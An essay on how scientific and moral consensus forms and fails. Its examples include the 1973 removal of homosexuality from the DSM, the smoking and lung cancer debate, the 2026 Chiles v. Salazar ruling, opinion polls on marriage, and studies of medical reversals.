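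## How did homosexuality stop being classed as a mental disorder?

The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), its official list of mental disorders. The first edition, in 1952, included homosexuality. In December 1973 the Association's trustees voted to remove it, and the members upheld that decision in a ballot the next year. Critics have complained ever since that psychiatrists settled a scientific question by voting on it. They are partly right about what happened, but whether homosexuality was a disorder was only partly a scientific question.

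### Why psychiatrists called it an illness

In 1886 the German psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing described homosexuality as a degenerative disorder. Sigmund Freud disagreed. He thought everyone is born with bisexual tendencies and that gay adults had stopped at an early stage of development, but he wrote in 1935 that homosexuality "cannot be classified as an illness" and doubted that therapy could change it.

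According to *Out of DSM*, a history by the psychiatrist Drescher (2015), most psychoanalysts of the next generation rejected both of Freud's conclusions. They followed Sandor Rado, who held that heterosexuality was the only biological norm and that gay people avoided the other sex out of a fear their parents had caused. They also claimed that analysis could cure homosexuality. Psychoanalysts strongly influenced American psychiatry in the mid-20th century, so the first DSM listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance". The second edition, in 1968, called it a "sexual deviation".

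The evidence that homosexuality was a disorder came mostly from psychiatric patients, though some theories relied on prisoners. In a 1962 study, Irving Bieber and colleagues compared 106 gay men with 100 straight men, but all of them were in psychoanalysis, and their own analysts filled in the questionnaires. People who seek psychiatric help are more likely to be unhappy, so such samples could not show that gay people in general were disturbed. Drescher adds that nobody ever properly verified the cures that Bieber and others reported.

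Some of the theorists also disliked the people they described. The psychoanalyst Edmund Bergler told readers in 1956 that he had no bias against homosexuals, then called them "essentially disagreeable people".

Even so, some early gay organisations welcomed the diagnosis. Anderson-Smith (2018) explains in *The lasting legacy of Dr Anonymous* that many of their members thought it better to be ill than to be a criminal. The Mattachine Society, founded in 1950, invited psychiatrists who held the illness theory to give talks.

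### What researchers found outside the clinic

For studies published in 1948 and 1953, the biologist Alfred Kinsey interviewed thousands of Americans who were not psychiatric patients. He found that homosexuality was much more common than psychiatrists believed. His best-known figure, 10%, overestimated how many people are gay, partly because he relied on volunteers. Drescher puts the modern estimate at 1% to 4%. In 1951 Clellan Ford and Frank Beach reported that homosexual behaviour also occurred in many other cultures and in animals.

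These findings refuted the claim that homosexuality was extremely rare, but they could not show that it was healthy, because diseases can be common, like tooth decay, or occur in animals, like cancer. Kinsey's more useful contribution was to show that most gay people had never been in the psychiatrists' samples.

The psychologist Evelyn Hooker tested the claim of illness more directly. In a study published in 1957, she gave psychological tests to 30 gay men and 30 straight men matched for age, education and IQ. None of them were psychiatric patients. The tests included the Rorschach, in which people say what they see in inkblots. Experts who did not know which men were gay rated how well adjusted each man was. Their ratings showed no difference between the groups, and they could not reliably tell from the answers which men were gay.

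Hooker left out men in treatment, so her study can't show whether disturbance was equally common among all gay and straight men, and 30 men per group is too few to detect a modest difference. Psychologists have also come to doubt how much inkblot tests reveal about anyone. But many psychiatrists of the time believed that all gay men were severely disturbed, and a few dozen well-adjusted gay men were enough to refute that. Those psychiatrists could hardly object to the tests, because clinicians relied on them.

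American psychiatrists mostly ignored this research, and some were extremely hostile to Kinsey's. In the 1960s there was probably close to a consensus among psychiatrists that homosexuality was a disorder, though a few, such as the analyst Judd Marmor, disagreed in print. There was no such consensus among experts if sex researchers are counted too.

### From the first protests to the ballot

By the 1960s some activists had stopped looking to psychiatrists for help. Frank Kameny, an astronomer who had lost his government job because he was gay, thought the movement could not succeed while the diagnosis remained. In 1970 activists picketed the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting in San Francisco and disrupted panels on homosexuality. The next year the organisers let Kameny and fellow activist Barbara Gittings speak on a panel, but protesters still stormed the podium at the opening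 ceremony.

Gittings wanted a gay psychiatrist on the panel at the 1972 meeting in Dallas, but for months everyone she asked refused. John Fryer, who had already lost two posts because of his sexuality, finally agreed to appear in disguise. He wore an oversized tuxedo, a curly wig and a distorted rubber mask of Richard Nixon, and spoke through a microphone that altered his voice. "I am a homosexual," he began. "I am a psychiatrist." The audience gave him a standing ovation. Fryer later said that one of the men applauding near the front had fired him. He did not publicly reveal that he was the man in the mask until 1994.

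The formal process began in March 1973 with a resolution from Association members in northern New England who wanted the diagnosis deleted, according to *Courageous Actions Led to Removal of Homosexuality as a Diagnosis in DSM* (2019), an account in the Association's newspaper, Psychiatric News. Supporters and opponents debated the change at that year's annual meeting. Meanwhile, Robert Spitzer, a member of the committee responsible for the list of diagnoses, reviewed the other disorders to see what they had in common. He concluded that nearly all of them regularly caused distress or were associated with a general impairment in social functioning. Homosexuality did not meet either criterion, so the committee agreed that it was not in itself a disorder. Several other bodies within the Association reviewed the recommendation, its Assembly approved it in November, and the trustees confirmed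 it in December.

Psychoanalysts who objected to the trustees' decision petitioned for a ballot of all members. The APA Foundation, the Association's charitable arm, reports 5,854 votes in favour of the decision and 3,810 against, with 367 abstentions. About half of the roughly 20,000 members did not vote. The usual figure of 58% in favour counts the abstentions, and excluding them raises it to 61%.

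### What stayed in the manual

In 1973 the trustees replaced the old diagnosis with a narrower one, for people whose attraction to their own sex distressed them. A version of that diagnosis remained until 1987, though popular accounts often end the story in 1973.

| Year | Edition | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | DSM-I | Homosexuality, as a sociopathic personality disturbance |
| 1968 | DSM-II | Homosexuality, as a sexual deviation |
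| 1973 | DSM-II, revised | Sexual orientation disturbance, for people distressed by their attraction to their own sex |
| 1980 | DSM-III | Ego-dystonic homosexuality, for much the same group |
| 1987 | DSM-III-R | No separate diagnosis |

The narrower diagnosis gave therapists a reason to keep trying to make gay patients straight, and presumably helped them bill insurers for it. Drescher describes the diagnosis as a political compromise. Critics asked whether a short person unhappy about being short, or a black person unhappy about being black, also had a mental disorder. The Association had no good answer and dropped the category.

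The World Health Organization removed homosexuality from its classification of diseases in 1990, but for almost three more decades it kept a category for people distressed by their orientation. According to Psychiatric News, the US government was still refusing entry to gay foreigners in 1989 on the ground that they were mentally ill.

### Did psychiatrists settle a scientific question by vote?

In *Homosexuality and American Psychiatry* (1981), the best-known history of the decision, Ronald Bayer argues that psychiatrists acted under pressure from activists and a changing society, without being forced to by any scientific discovery. He also argues that moral beliefs about sex had shaped the earlier diagnosis. Drescher, who supports the decision, agrees that activism was its main cause.

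Opponents such as Bieber and the psychoanalyst Charles Socarides thought the trustees had surrendered to protesters who had disrupted the Association's meetings for two years. They often said that science cannot be decided by a vote, and they believed the decision disregarded decades of clinical experience.

The protests do explain why the change came in 1973. Hooker's study was 16 years old by then and Kinsey's first report was 25, so the evidence had not suddenly changed. But this reflects at least as badly on the psychiatrists who had ignored the evidence until the protests as it does on the decision to change the classification. Pressure had also supported the old view. Gay psychiatrists knew the most about whether gay people could lead healthy lives, and they risked their careers if they said so. Agreement among experts is much weaker evidence when those most likely to disagree have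 to hide their identity to do so.

Defenders of the decision often reply that its opponents had asked for the vote. This is a fair answer to the slogan, since people who petition for a vote can't easily complain that one took place, but it doesn't show that voting is a good way to judge evidence. Drescher adds that the members voted only on whether to support the trustees and the process behind their decision, not on whether homosexuality was an illness. That distinction seems weak, because everyone knew what a defeat for the trustees would mean.

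A better reply to the charge of "science by vote" is that somebody has to decide what goes into a manual. A committee had decided to include homosexuality, and nobody called that science by vote. The ballot determined what the Association would publish, and it could not change how gay men did on Hooker's tests. But it did measure opinion, and 38% of those who returned a ballot opposed the new view, so it was not yet a consensus. The profession came to agree after the official position had changed.

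### What makes a condition a disorder?

Spitzer's argument had two premises:

- A condition is a mental disorder only if it regularly causes distress or goes with a general impairment in social functioning.
- Homosexuality often does neither.

The second premise is mostly factual, and studies like Hooker's support it. The first is a proposal about how to use the word "disorder". Spitzer devised the proposal while considering homosexuality, and opponents could object to that. But the Association later applied much the same test to the other conditions in the 1980 edition, so it was more than an excuse for removing homosexuality.

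Applying the test still requires value judgements. An analyst who agreed with Rado could say that a man who can't form a sexual relationship with a woman is impaired by definition. Someone else could reply that he isn't impaired if he doesn't want one and is happy with another man.

Distress raises a different problem, because it can come from outside the person. Spitzer noted in 1981 that many people thought gay people would never be distressed by their orientation if society did not discriminate against them. In the nineteenth century a doctor invented "drapetomania", a supposed disease that made slaves run away. Slaves who ran away were surely distressed, and their owners would have said they functioned badly, so distress and impairment alone don't explain why the diagnosis was bogus. The obvious explanation is that nothing had gone wrong inside them.

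In 1992 Jerome Wakefield, an American scholar of psychiatric diagnosis, built on this idea by defining a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. Some mechanism in the person must fail to do what it evolved to do, which is a question of fact, and the failure must harm the person by the standards of their culture, which is a question of value. An adult who can't read because nobody taught her is worse off but has no disorder, while one who can't learn to read because part of her brain doesn't work properly has one.

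Biologists have not settled whether exclusive attraction to one's own sex involves a dysfunction in Wakefield's sense. One could argue that it does, since sexual attraction evolved because it leads to reproduction, or that it doesn't, since natural selection tolerates or even favours some variety in whom people desire. Psychiatrists don't have to wait for an answer, because on Wakefield's definition being gay is not a disorder if it does a person no harm.

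Many Americans in 1952 believed that a gay life was a harm in itself. Under the definition, if harm depends on a culture's standards and homosexuality involves a dysfunction, it could have been a disorder then but not now, although gay people themselves had not changed. Most people today would rather say that those Americans were wrong about what is harmful. That is a moral claim, which neither Hooker's tests nor the analysts' case notes could prove.

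Correcting the psychiatrists' factual mistakes removed most of the case for the diagnosis, but someone who thought homosexuality was bad in itself could have accepted every correction and still classed it as a disorder.

### The argument in *Chiles v. Salazar*

People who distrust a medical consensus often cite this episode, and the US Supreme Court also cited it in 2026. In 2019 Colorado banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity (conversion therapy). Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, sued, arguing that the ban violated her right to free speech. The American Psychological Association (2025) filed a brief in support of Colorado, together with twelve other professional bodies and the American Psychiatric Association, which had once listed homosexuality as a disorder.

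Chiles lost in the federal appeals court, but Judge Harris Hartz dissented, pointing out that the mental-health establishment had called homosexuality a disorder not long ago, according to The Daily Signal's *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar*. At the Supreme Court hearing in October 2025, Colorado relied on the agreement of every major professional healthcare association that conversion therapy is ineffective and can be harmful. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Samuel Alito brought up *Buck v. Bell*, in which the court had relied on medical opinion to allow forced sterilisation. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a state can "pick a side" when medical experts disagree. Balls & Strikes, a website critical of the court's conservative majority, objected that the relevant experts did not disagree, since the main professional bodies had all condemned the practice.

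The US Supreme Court ruled for Chiles in *Chiles v. Salazar* by eight votes to one on 31 March 2026. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued for the majority that, when psychiatrists still considered homosexuality a disorder, Colorado's reasoning would have let a state ban counsellors from telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them, and courts would probably have upheld the ban. Medical consensus "is not static", he wrote, so today's standard of care can't limit what professionals may say tomorrow. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed that the Constitution would treat such a mirror-image law the same way as Colorado's.

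Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, accepted that consensus changes but argued that a state can still act on what doctors currently believe. If the standard of care changes, she wrote, the legislature can change the law. She also thought a court should be suspicious of a ban that departs substantially from medical opinion, because the state may really be trying to silence a view.

The Supreme Court majority in *Chiles v. Salazar* held that the lower courts had used too lenient a test for a law that restricts speech, and sent the case back to them, as Howe (2026) reports in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*. It did not find that conversion therapy works or that the professional bodies are wrong about it. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Statement on the Supreme Court Decision in Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) repeated that conversion therapy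 is not a legitimate treatment. The 1973 reversal shows that psychiatrists can be wrong, which is a reason to examine their evidence, but it is not evidence against that statement. The evidence for the old diagnosis was poor in ways that anyone could have checked.

Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) accuses the Supreme Court of inconsistency because in 2025 it let Tennessee ban puberty blockers for minors with gender dysphoria, but it would not let Colorado act on a broad consensus about conversion therapy. The rulings are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because Tennessee's law restricted drugs, while Colorado's, as applied to Chiles, restricted speech. If that distinction explains the rulings, the Colorado decision depended mostly on the free-speech argument and much less on the history of the DSM.

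That history gives some support to both sides. The majority might point out that Kameny, Gittings and Fryer changed psychiatrists' minds by speaking freely. But they spoke at conferences, where Colorado's law left counsellors free to criticise the consensus. In her dissent, quoted in Ms. Magazine's *14 Powerful Lines From Justice Jackson's Dissent on Conversion Therapy* (2026), Jackson makes the same distinction between debate within the profession and the treatment of a patient.

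The line would have been little comfort to a gay teenager in 1965 whose counsellor was required by law to treat him as ill. The legislature could have repealed that law after 1973, but by then he would have been an adult. If today's consensus is right, the majority's rule similarly leaves teenagers to be harmed before the law can help them. Gorsuch contrasted Colorado's ban with malpractice suits, in which a patient has to prove an injury. A teenager therefore can't sue until the therapy has already harmed them.

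## How does a contested question become settled?

Experts can also move from dispute to agreement. In 1950 doctors disagreed about why deaths from lung cancer were rising so fast. By the mid-1960s few doubted that cigarettes were the main cause, although nobody had run an experiment that assigned people to smoke.

### Smoking and lung cancer

Doll and Hill (1950), two British researchers, began with two possible causes of the increase in lung cancer. One was air pollution from car exhausts, tarred roads, gasworks and coal fires, and the other was tobacco. Cigarette smoking and some kinds of pollution had both increased along with the disease, so researchers couldn't distinguish between the two causes from the trends alone. There was only a little direct evidence, such as Müller's 1939 finding in Germany that 3 of 86 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14 of 86 healthy men.

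Doll and Hill ran a larger case-control study, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. They matched 709 lung cancer patients with 709 other hospital patients of the same sex and about the same age. Among the men, 2 of the 649 with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 without it. In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published a similar result the same year.

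Sick people might exaggerate how much they had smoked, and interviewers might press them harder. Doll and Hill checked for this by looking at patients who had been wrongly diagnosed with lung cancer at the time of their interviews. These patients' smoking habits resembled those of the comparison group.

A cohort study avoids the problem by recording people's habits first and then waiting to see who dies. In 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to Britain's doctors, and about 40,000 sent usable replies. Burney (1959), then the US Surgeon General, gave these death rates from lung cancer:

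| Smoking habit | Deaths per 100,000 a year | Compared with non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1 |
| Light | 47 | about 7 times |
| Moderate | 86 | about 12 times |
| Heavy | 166 | about 24 times |

Doctors who had given up smoking had a lower risk than those who continued, especially if they had stopped at least ten years earlier.

Ronald Fisher, the statistician who had defended eugenics, accepted that smokers got more lung cancer, but suggested that a gene might make people both want to smoke and prone to the disease. He pointed out that identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins, which suggests that genes influence smoking. He also complained, reasonably, that researchers kept repeating the same kind of observation. If a hidden gene biased one such study, it would bias the others too.

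Fisher's objection needed an answer even though he smoked a pipe and was a paid consultant to the tobacco industry. *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) quotes the epidemiologist Paul Stolley, who thought Fisher sounded like "a man with an axe to grind".

### The answer to Fisher

Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), answered by asking how common such a gene would have to be. Suppose smoking is harmless. People without the gene get lung cancer at a rate *a*, and people with it at a higher rate *b*. A share p₁ of smokers have the gene, and a share p₀ of non-smokers. Then:

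Risk for smokers = a + (b − a)p₁

Risk for non-smokers = a + (b − a)p₀

If *a* were zero, the ratio of the first risk to the second would be exactly p₁ ÷ p₀. A positive *a* adds the same amount to both risks, which brings the ratio closer to 1, so it can never be greater than p₁ ÷ p₀. If smokers have nine times the risk, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Since no more than 100% of smokers can have the gene, no more than 11% of non-smokers can have it.

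Even that is usually too generous to the gene. Suppose it multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 20, and that 10% of non-smokers and every single smoker have it:

20 ÷ (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20) = 20 ÷ 2.9 = 6.9

A powerful gene that all smokers shared would still not produce a ninefold difference.

The data on British doctors made Fisher's genetic explanation harder to defend. The gene would have to be at least 24 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers, with light and moderate smokers in between. It would also have to be rarer among people who had quit long ago than among those who had quit recently. Such a gene was conceivable, but nobody had found one.

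In 2008 geneticists found variants linked to both heavy smoking and lung cancer, so Fisher was right that such genes exist. But each copy raises the risk of lung cancer by only about 30%, far too little to explain why smokers get the disease so much more often than nonsmokers.

Cornfield and colleagues' argument works because the difference in risk between smokers and non-smokers is so large. If people who eat a certain food have 1.2 times the usual risk of heart disease, a hidden cause need only be 1.2 times as common among them, and it is easy to think of candidates, such as income or exercise. This is one reason population studies have done less to settle arguments about diet.

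### The 1964 report

By 1957 a study group that included members of the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute had concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt". The tobacco companies disagreed. In *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory*, Little (1960), writing as scientific director of their research committee, stressed that lung cancer was complex and that there were many possible causes to consider. The committee had given scientists about $3.5 million over six years.

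The next Surgeon General, Luther Terry, appointed ten scientists and doctors to review the evidence. He left out anyone who had already taken a public position, and he let the tobacco industry object to candidates. The committee acknowledged that statistics alone can't prove a cause, and it also asked whether different studies agreed, how strong the link was, whether the smoking came before the disease, and whether the result fitted what was known from studies of animals and human tissue. It concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and that the evidence for women, though thinner, pointed the same way.

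Terry announced the committee's findings on 11 January 1964. The report (Public Health Service, 1964) was a review, so its main contribution was a judgement on existing evidence. The industry had been allowed to vet the committee, which made it hard to dismiss the members as campaigners.

### Can citations show when a dispute ended?

An official report gives a convenient date for a consensus, but researchers may have agreed years earlier. *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), by the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman, presents an algorithm designed to find when they agreed from citations, without asking experts. It treats papers as points and citations as lines between them, then sorts the points into groups so that as many lines as possible stay inside a group. The network's modularity is the share of lines that stay inside groups, minus the share expected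 if papers cited one another at random.

Suppose a field has two camps of equal size. If citations were random, half would stay inside a camp. If 90% do, the modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If 55% do, it is 0.05. High modularity suggests rival camps, and modularity that falls and stays low suggests agreement. Modularity also tends to vary with the size of the network, so Shwed and Bearman adjust for the number of papers.

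Shwed and Bearman found that disputes follow different paths. In *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012), their example of a "spiral" is climate research, in which scientists answer one question quickly and move on to new ones. Smoking research in the 1950s was "cyclical", because it kept returning to the same question. Research on vaccines and autism was "flat", because scientists were mostly responding to irrelevant criticism from outside.

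According to The Conversation, their measure showed agreement on climate by the early 1990s, before the UN's climate panel declared in 1995 that there was strong evidence of human influence. *Discover* magazine named the emergence of a consensus one of its top science stories of 2004, more than a decade after the measure showed agreement. Oreskes describes this delay in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*.

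On smoking, the measure showed agreement only after the 1964 report, and it still found a good deal of dispute in the 1970s. The Conversation attributes this to biased research paid for by the tobacco companies. That is plausible in general, and in *Influence and seepage*, a computer simulation of climate science, a minority that resists the evidence delays agreement without preventing it. But when Shwed and Bearman interviewed the scientists behind the disputes of the 1970s, they learned that these scientists had been working on a safer cigarette, according to the project summary on Grantome. Shwed (2015), in *Robust Science*, adds that this work, done in collaboration with the industry, helped lead researchers to discover the dangers of passive smoking.

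Someone trying to make cigarettes less dangerous presumably accepts that ordinary ones are dangerous. So the measure probably detected a division over what to do next, and the date it gives for agreement on lung cancer is probably too late. This supports one of the objections Bruggeman and colleagues raise in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012), that Shwed and Bearman treat missing citations as a sign of disagreement. Researchers also fail to cite each other because they work on different problems.

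### The global cooling story

Climate scientists in the 1970s disagreed about whether the planet would warm or cool, and they settled the question during that decade. They never had a consensus that an ice age was coming. Peterson and colleagues found far more papers that pointed to warming than to cooling.

In 1963 J. Murray Mitchell used records from nearly 200 weather stations to show that average global temperatures had fallen since the 1940s. Later work found that the cooling was mostly in the Northern Hemisphere. Industry was emitting carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and fine particles called aerosols, many of which cool it by reflecting sunlight. Nobody knew which effect would be larger. In 1971 Rasool and Schneider calculated that four times as much aerosol might be enough to start an ice age.

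Other scientists quickly found mistakes in that calculation, and Schneider himself helped correct it. He and Rasool had overestimated the cooling from aerosols and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide. James Hansen's group then tested a model on the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Bali, which had thrown aerosols into the atmosphere. The model reproduced the size and timing of the cooling that followed. By 1978 Hansen and his colleagues had concluded that greenhouse warming was now the stronger effect. Peterson and colleagues list 13 papers on the warming side and none on the cooling side for 1978 and 1979, the last two years they checked.

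Journalists contributed to the confusion, and politicians did worse. The 1975 *Newsweek* story quoted four scientists by name, none of whom made a forecast. In 2003 the former US energy secretary James Schlesinger quoted a 1972 National Science Board report as saying that the present warm period should be ending, but he left out its statements that the next glacial age was "some 20,000 years from now" and that humans might already have changed the climate's course.

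### Marriage and public opinion

People have also come to agree on some moral questions. In 1958 Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. The figure was 20% in 1968, a year after the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans in *Loving v. Virginia*. It reached 48% in 1991 and 94% in 2021.

Support for same-sex marriage rose faster but has not gone nearly as far. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) puts it at 27% in 1996 and 71% in 2022 and 2023. It then fell to 69% in 2024, 68% in 2025 and 65% in May 2026. Most of the fall was among Republicans:

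| Support for legal same-sex marriage | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 87% | 87% |
| Independents | 73% | 67% |
| Republicans | 55% | 37% |
| All adults | 71% | 65% |

The share of Americans who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable also fell, from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2025 and 62% in 2026.

Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) of the Associated Press say overall acceptance has "flattened", while Gallup thinks it has begun to decline. The Progressive's *A Sad Decline in Support for Same-Sex Marriage* (2026) gives the latest sample as 1,001 adults, so the margin of error is roughly 4 percentage points. The drop from 2025 to 2026 could therefore be due to chance, but the 18-point drop among Republicans almost certainly isn't.

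Part of the argument over same-sex marriage was factual. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2013, Justice Antonin Scalia said that sociologists disagreed considerably about whether being raised by a same-sex couple harms children. *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (adams and Light, 2015) tested this claim by applying Shwed and Bearman's method to 19,430 publications. Separate clusters of papers had merged between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s. Because this merging doesn't show what researchers agreed on, adams and Light also read the most-cited papers. Early studies had mixed results, partly because many of the children had been through a divorce. When researchers compared lesbian single mothers with other single mothers, they increasingly found no difference.

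In 2012, Mark Regnerus and Loren Marks objected that most of these studies did not use representative samples. In reply, adams and Light say this concedes that the consensus exists. That is true, but the critics' complaint was that researchers had agreed too soon. Cheng and Powell's reanalysis of Regnerus's own representative survey is a better answer, because its results supported the "no differences" view.

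Even so, this research could not settle whether same-sex couples should be allowed to marry. Children of poor parents do worse on average, but almost nobody concludes that poor people shouldn't be allowed to marry.

### What does "settled" mean without a decisive experiment?

There was no decisive experiment on smoking either. The question became settled because the alternatives to causation required increasingly unlikely assumptions. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* describes how to recognise when a question has reached this point. Researchers start to take the claim for granted, journals lose interest in studies that merely confirm it, and textbooks present it without competing claims, though all of this can also happen to a false claim.

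Moral arguments can also become harder to maintain. Opponents of same-sex marriage have often said that marriage exists for having children. Supporters reply that infertile couples and 80-year-olds may marry. An opponent can answer that marriage is for the kind of couple that can generally have children, even if a particular couple can't, but then has to explain why the kind of couple should matter more than the actual two people. The argument now depends on an extra premise that fewer people find convincing. Unlike Fisher, its defenders don't have to predict anything that death rates could contradict.

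Agreement alone is a poor guide to whether a moral question has been settled correctly. In 1958 more than nine in ten Americans disapproved of interracial marriage, about the same share as approve of it now. The better reason for confidence in today's answer is that the arguments for banning interracial marriage have held up badly. Defenders of the bans relied on false claims about the biology of race, and on the idea that the state may restrict whom people marry to keep the races apart. The people the bans harmed had little say in them. Philosophers who believe in moral truths would say that most Americans in 1958 were mistaken. Those who don't can still say that few people would keep the old view once they knew the facts and applied their principles consistently.

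A settled moral question can reopen. In 2000, most American officials would have called the ban on torture settled. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government approved waterboarding, and law professors debated whether judges should be able to issue torture warrants. Views changed because people were frightened and some gave more weight to preventing another attack, not because they had discovered that torture was less painful than they had thought.

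The fall in support for same-sex marriage is a weaker example, because that question was never settled. Even when support peaked, more than a quarter of Americans did not share it. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes. If Republicans changed their answer because their leaders did, the decline is weak evidence that their earlier answer was wrong. The same applies to Democrats who began supporting same-sex marriage after Barack Obama endorsed it in 2012.

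Factual questions can reopen too, but public opinion has much less bearing on them. If belief that smoking causes lung cancer fell by 18 points among Republicans, that would be a serious public health problem, but it would give doctors no new reason to doubt the death rates. Moral views have no equally independent check, so a change in opinion has to be judged by the reasons people give for it.

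## How often does consensus fail?

Famous reversals can't be used to estimate how often consensus fails, because an estimate requires a list of claims chosen without regard to whether they failed. Medicine has the best lists, since researchers regularly run trials of treatments that doctors already use. In the two largest counts, those trials reversed about a quarter and about two-fifths of the established practices they tested. The share of all medical practices that are wrong is probably much lower. Outside medicine, the counts are few and rough.

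### Trials of treatments already in use

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established medical practice. In 146 of them, the practice turned out to be no better than a lesser treatment, a result the paper calls a medical reversal. Another 138 reaffirmed the practice, and 79 were inconclusive.

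A striking medical reversal came a decade earlier. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those with many of them are more likely to die of a disturbed heart rhythm. Cardiologists widely prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, expecting them to save lives. In the early 1990s a randomised trial called CAST found that more patients died on the drugs than without them. *The reversal of cardiology practices* (Prasad and Cifu, 2013) cites an estimate that the practice killed 50,000 Americans.

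Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. They covered *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal* from 2011 to 2017. They found 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice, of which 1,373 tested a new practice and 1,644 tested an established one. They counted 396 reversals, after excluding 19 candidates contradicted by a systematic review (a study that gathers all the trials on a question).

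People can quote these studies for very different rates, depending on what they divide by:

| Reversals as a share of | Prasad and colleagues | Herrera-Perez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All original articles | 7% | 6% |
| Articles or trials about a medical practice | 11% | 13% |
| Those that tested an established practice | 40% | 24% |

Only the last row bears on how often doctors were wrong, because a trial of a new drug can't reverse an established practice. It is also the only row in which the studies clearly disagree. The lower rate in the later study probably doesn't mean that medicine became more reliable. That study classed 54% of its trials as tests of established practice, compared with 27% in the earlier one. It counted any practice that appeared in a guideline or that somebody used outside a trial, even if few doctors had adopted it. This broader definition adds many trials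 to the total but may add few reversals, which would lower the rate.

### Were these practices ever a consensus?

American and British obstetricians' colleges supported immediate delivery when a woman's waters broke a few weeks early, because they feared the baby would catch an infection. But in a trial with more than 1,800 participants, babies were no more likely to develop sepsis when doctors waited, and fewer had trouble breathing.

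Other practices among the 396 reversals were in use without near-unanimous support from the relevant experts. One was fitness trackers for people trying to lose weight. In a trial, the group with trackers lost 3.5 kilograms and the group without them lost 5.9. Another was padded hip protectors for elderly people, which doctors were prescribing even though earlier trials had given mixed results.

A practice also counts as reversed if a trial fails to find a benefit, which can happen because the trial is too small. One entry is the sleeping pill zopiclone, supposedly reversed by a trial in which 16 people took the pill and 12 took a placebo. Another is mammograms for women in their forties, based on a British trial with 160,921 participants. Its best estimate was that screening cut deaths from breast cancer by 17%, though the data were compatible with anything from 34% fewer deaths to 4% more.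 The US Preventive Services Task Force has recommended screening in that age group again since 2024, so it seems odd to list it as a practice that trials have refuted.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked their list of 396 reversals against systematic reviews, which confirmed 209, were inconclusive about 109, and did not cover the other 78. Counting only the confirmed reversals lowers the rate among tested practices from 24% to 13%. This standard is strict, since a reversal that nobody has reviewed may still be correct, but the drop shows how much the 24% figure depends on single trials.

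### Why tested practices exaggerate the rate

Prasad and Cifu went further than their data allowed when they wrote that "nearly half of medical practices (46%) may be in error". They mistakenly gave 146 out of 363 as 46%, when it is 40%. More seriously, they applied a rate among tested practices to all practices. Researchers don't choose what to test at random, and they are more likely to spend years on a trial if they suspect a treatment doesn't work.

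An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 1,000 medical practices. Experts consider 100 of them doubtful, and 60% of those are wrong. They consider the other 900 solid, and 5% of those are wrong. Trials reach half of the doubtful practices but only one in twenty of the solid ones:

| | Doubtful | Solid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practices | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
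| Wrong | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Tested | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Tested and wrong | 30 | 2.25 | 32.25 |

About 32 of the 95 tests (34%) lead to a reversal, but only 105 of the 1,000 practices (10.5%) are wrong. Applying the 34% figure to medicine as a whole would overestimate the error rate by a factor of about three.

Trials exaggerate the overall rate of wrong practices only if the practices experts doubt are more likely to be wrong than the ones they consider solid. If both groups were equally likely to be wrong, trials would give the correct rate, whichever practices they tested.

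It is also hard to learn much about the solid practices from a figure like 34%. If 20% of the solid practices were wrong instead of 5%, trials would end in a reversal 41% of the time, which is not much higher. But the share of all practices that are wrong would more than double, from 10.5% to 24%. The overall rate depends mainly on how often solid practices are wrong, because most practices are in that group, and trials barely measure this because they test so few of them.

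The practices that doctors trust most may be especially hard to test. Recruitment for CAST was slow because many cardiologists were so sure the drugs worked that they thought it unethical to risk giving a patient a placebo. If they had all refused to enroll patients, the drugs would still have counted as sound treatment.

Chance failures push the measured rate up further. Researchers often plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit they hope for, so one in five trials of a treatment that really has that benefit will miss it. In the example, about 63 of the 95 tested practices work. If a fifth of those failed their trial, there would be about 13 false reversals on top of the 32 real ones:

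(32.25 + 12.55) ÷ 95 = 47%

So trials could find that nearly half of the practices they test don't work even if only about one in ten of all practices is wrong. The real numbers are unknown, and the published counts don't show that they are close to these. Journals might add to the effect. Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that their list depends on what editors chose to publish, and editors may find an overturned treatment more interesting than a confirmed one.

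### How well do single results hold up?

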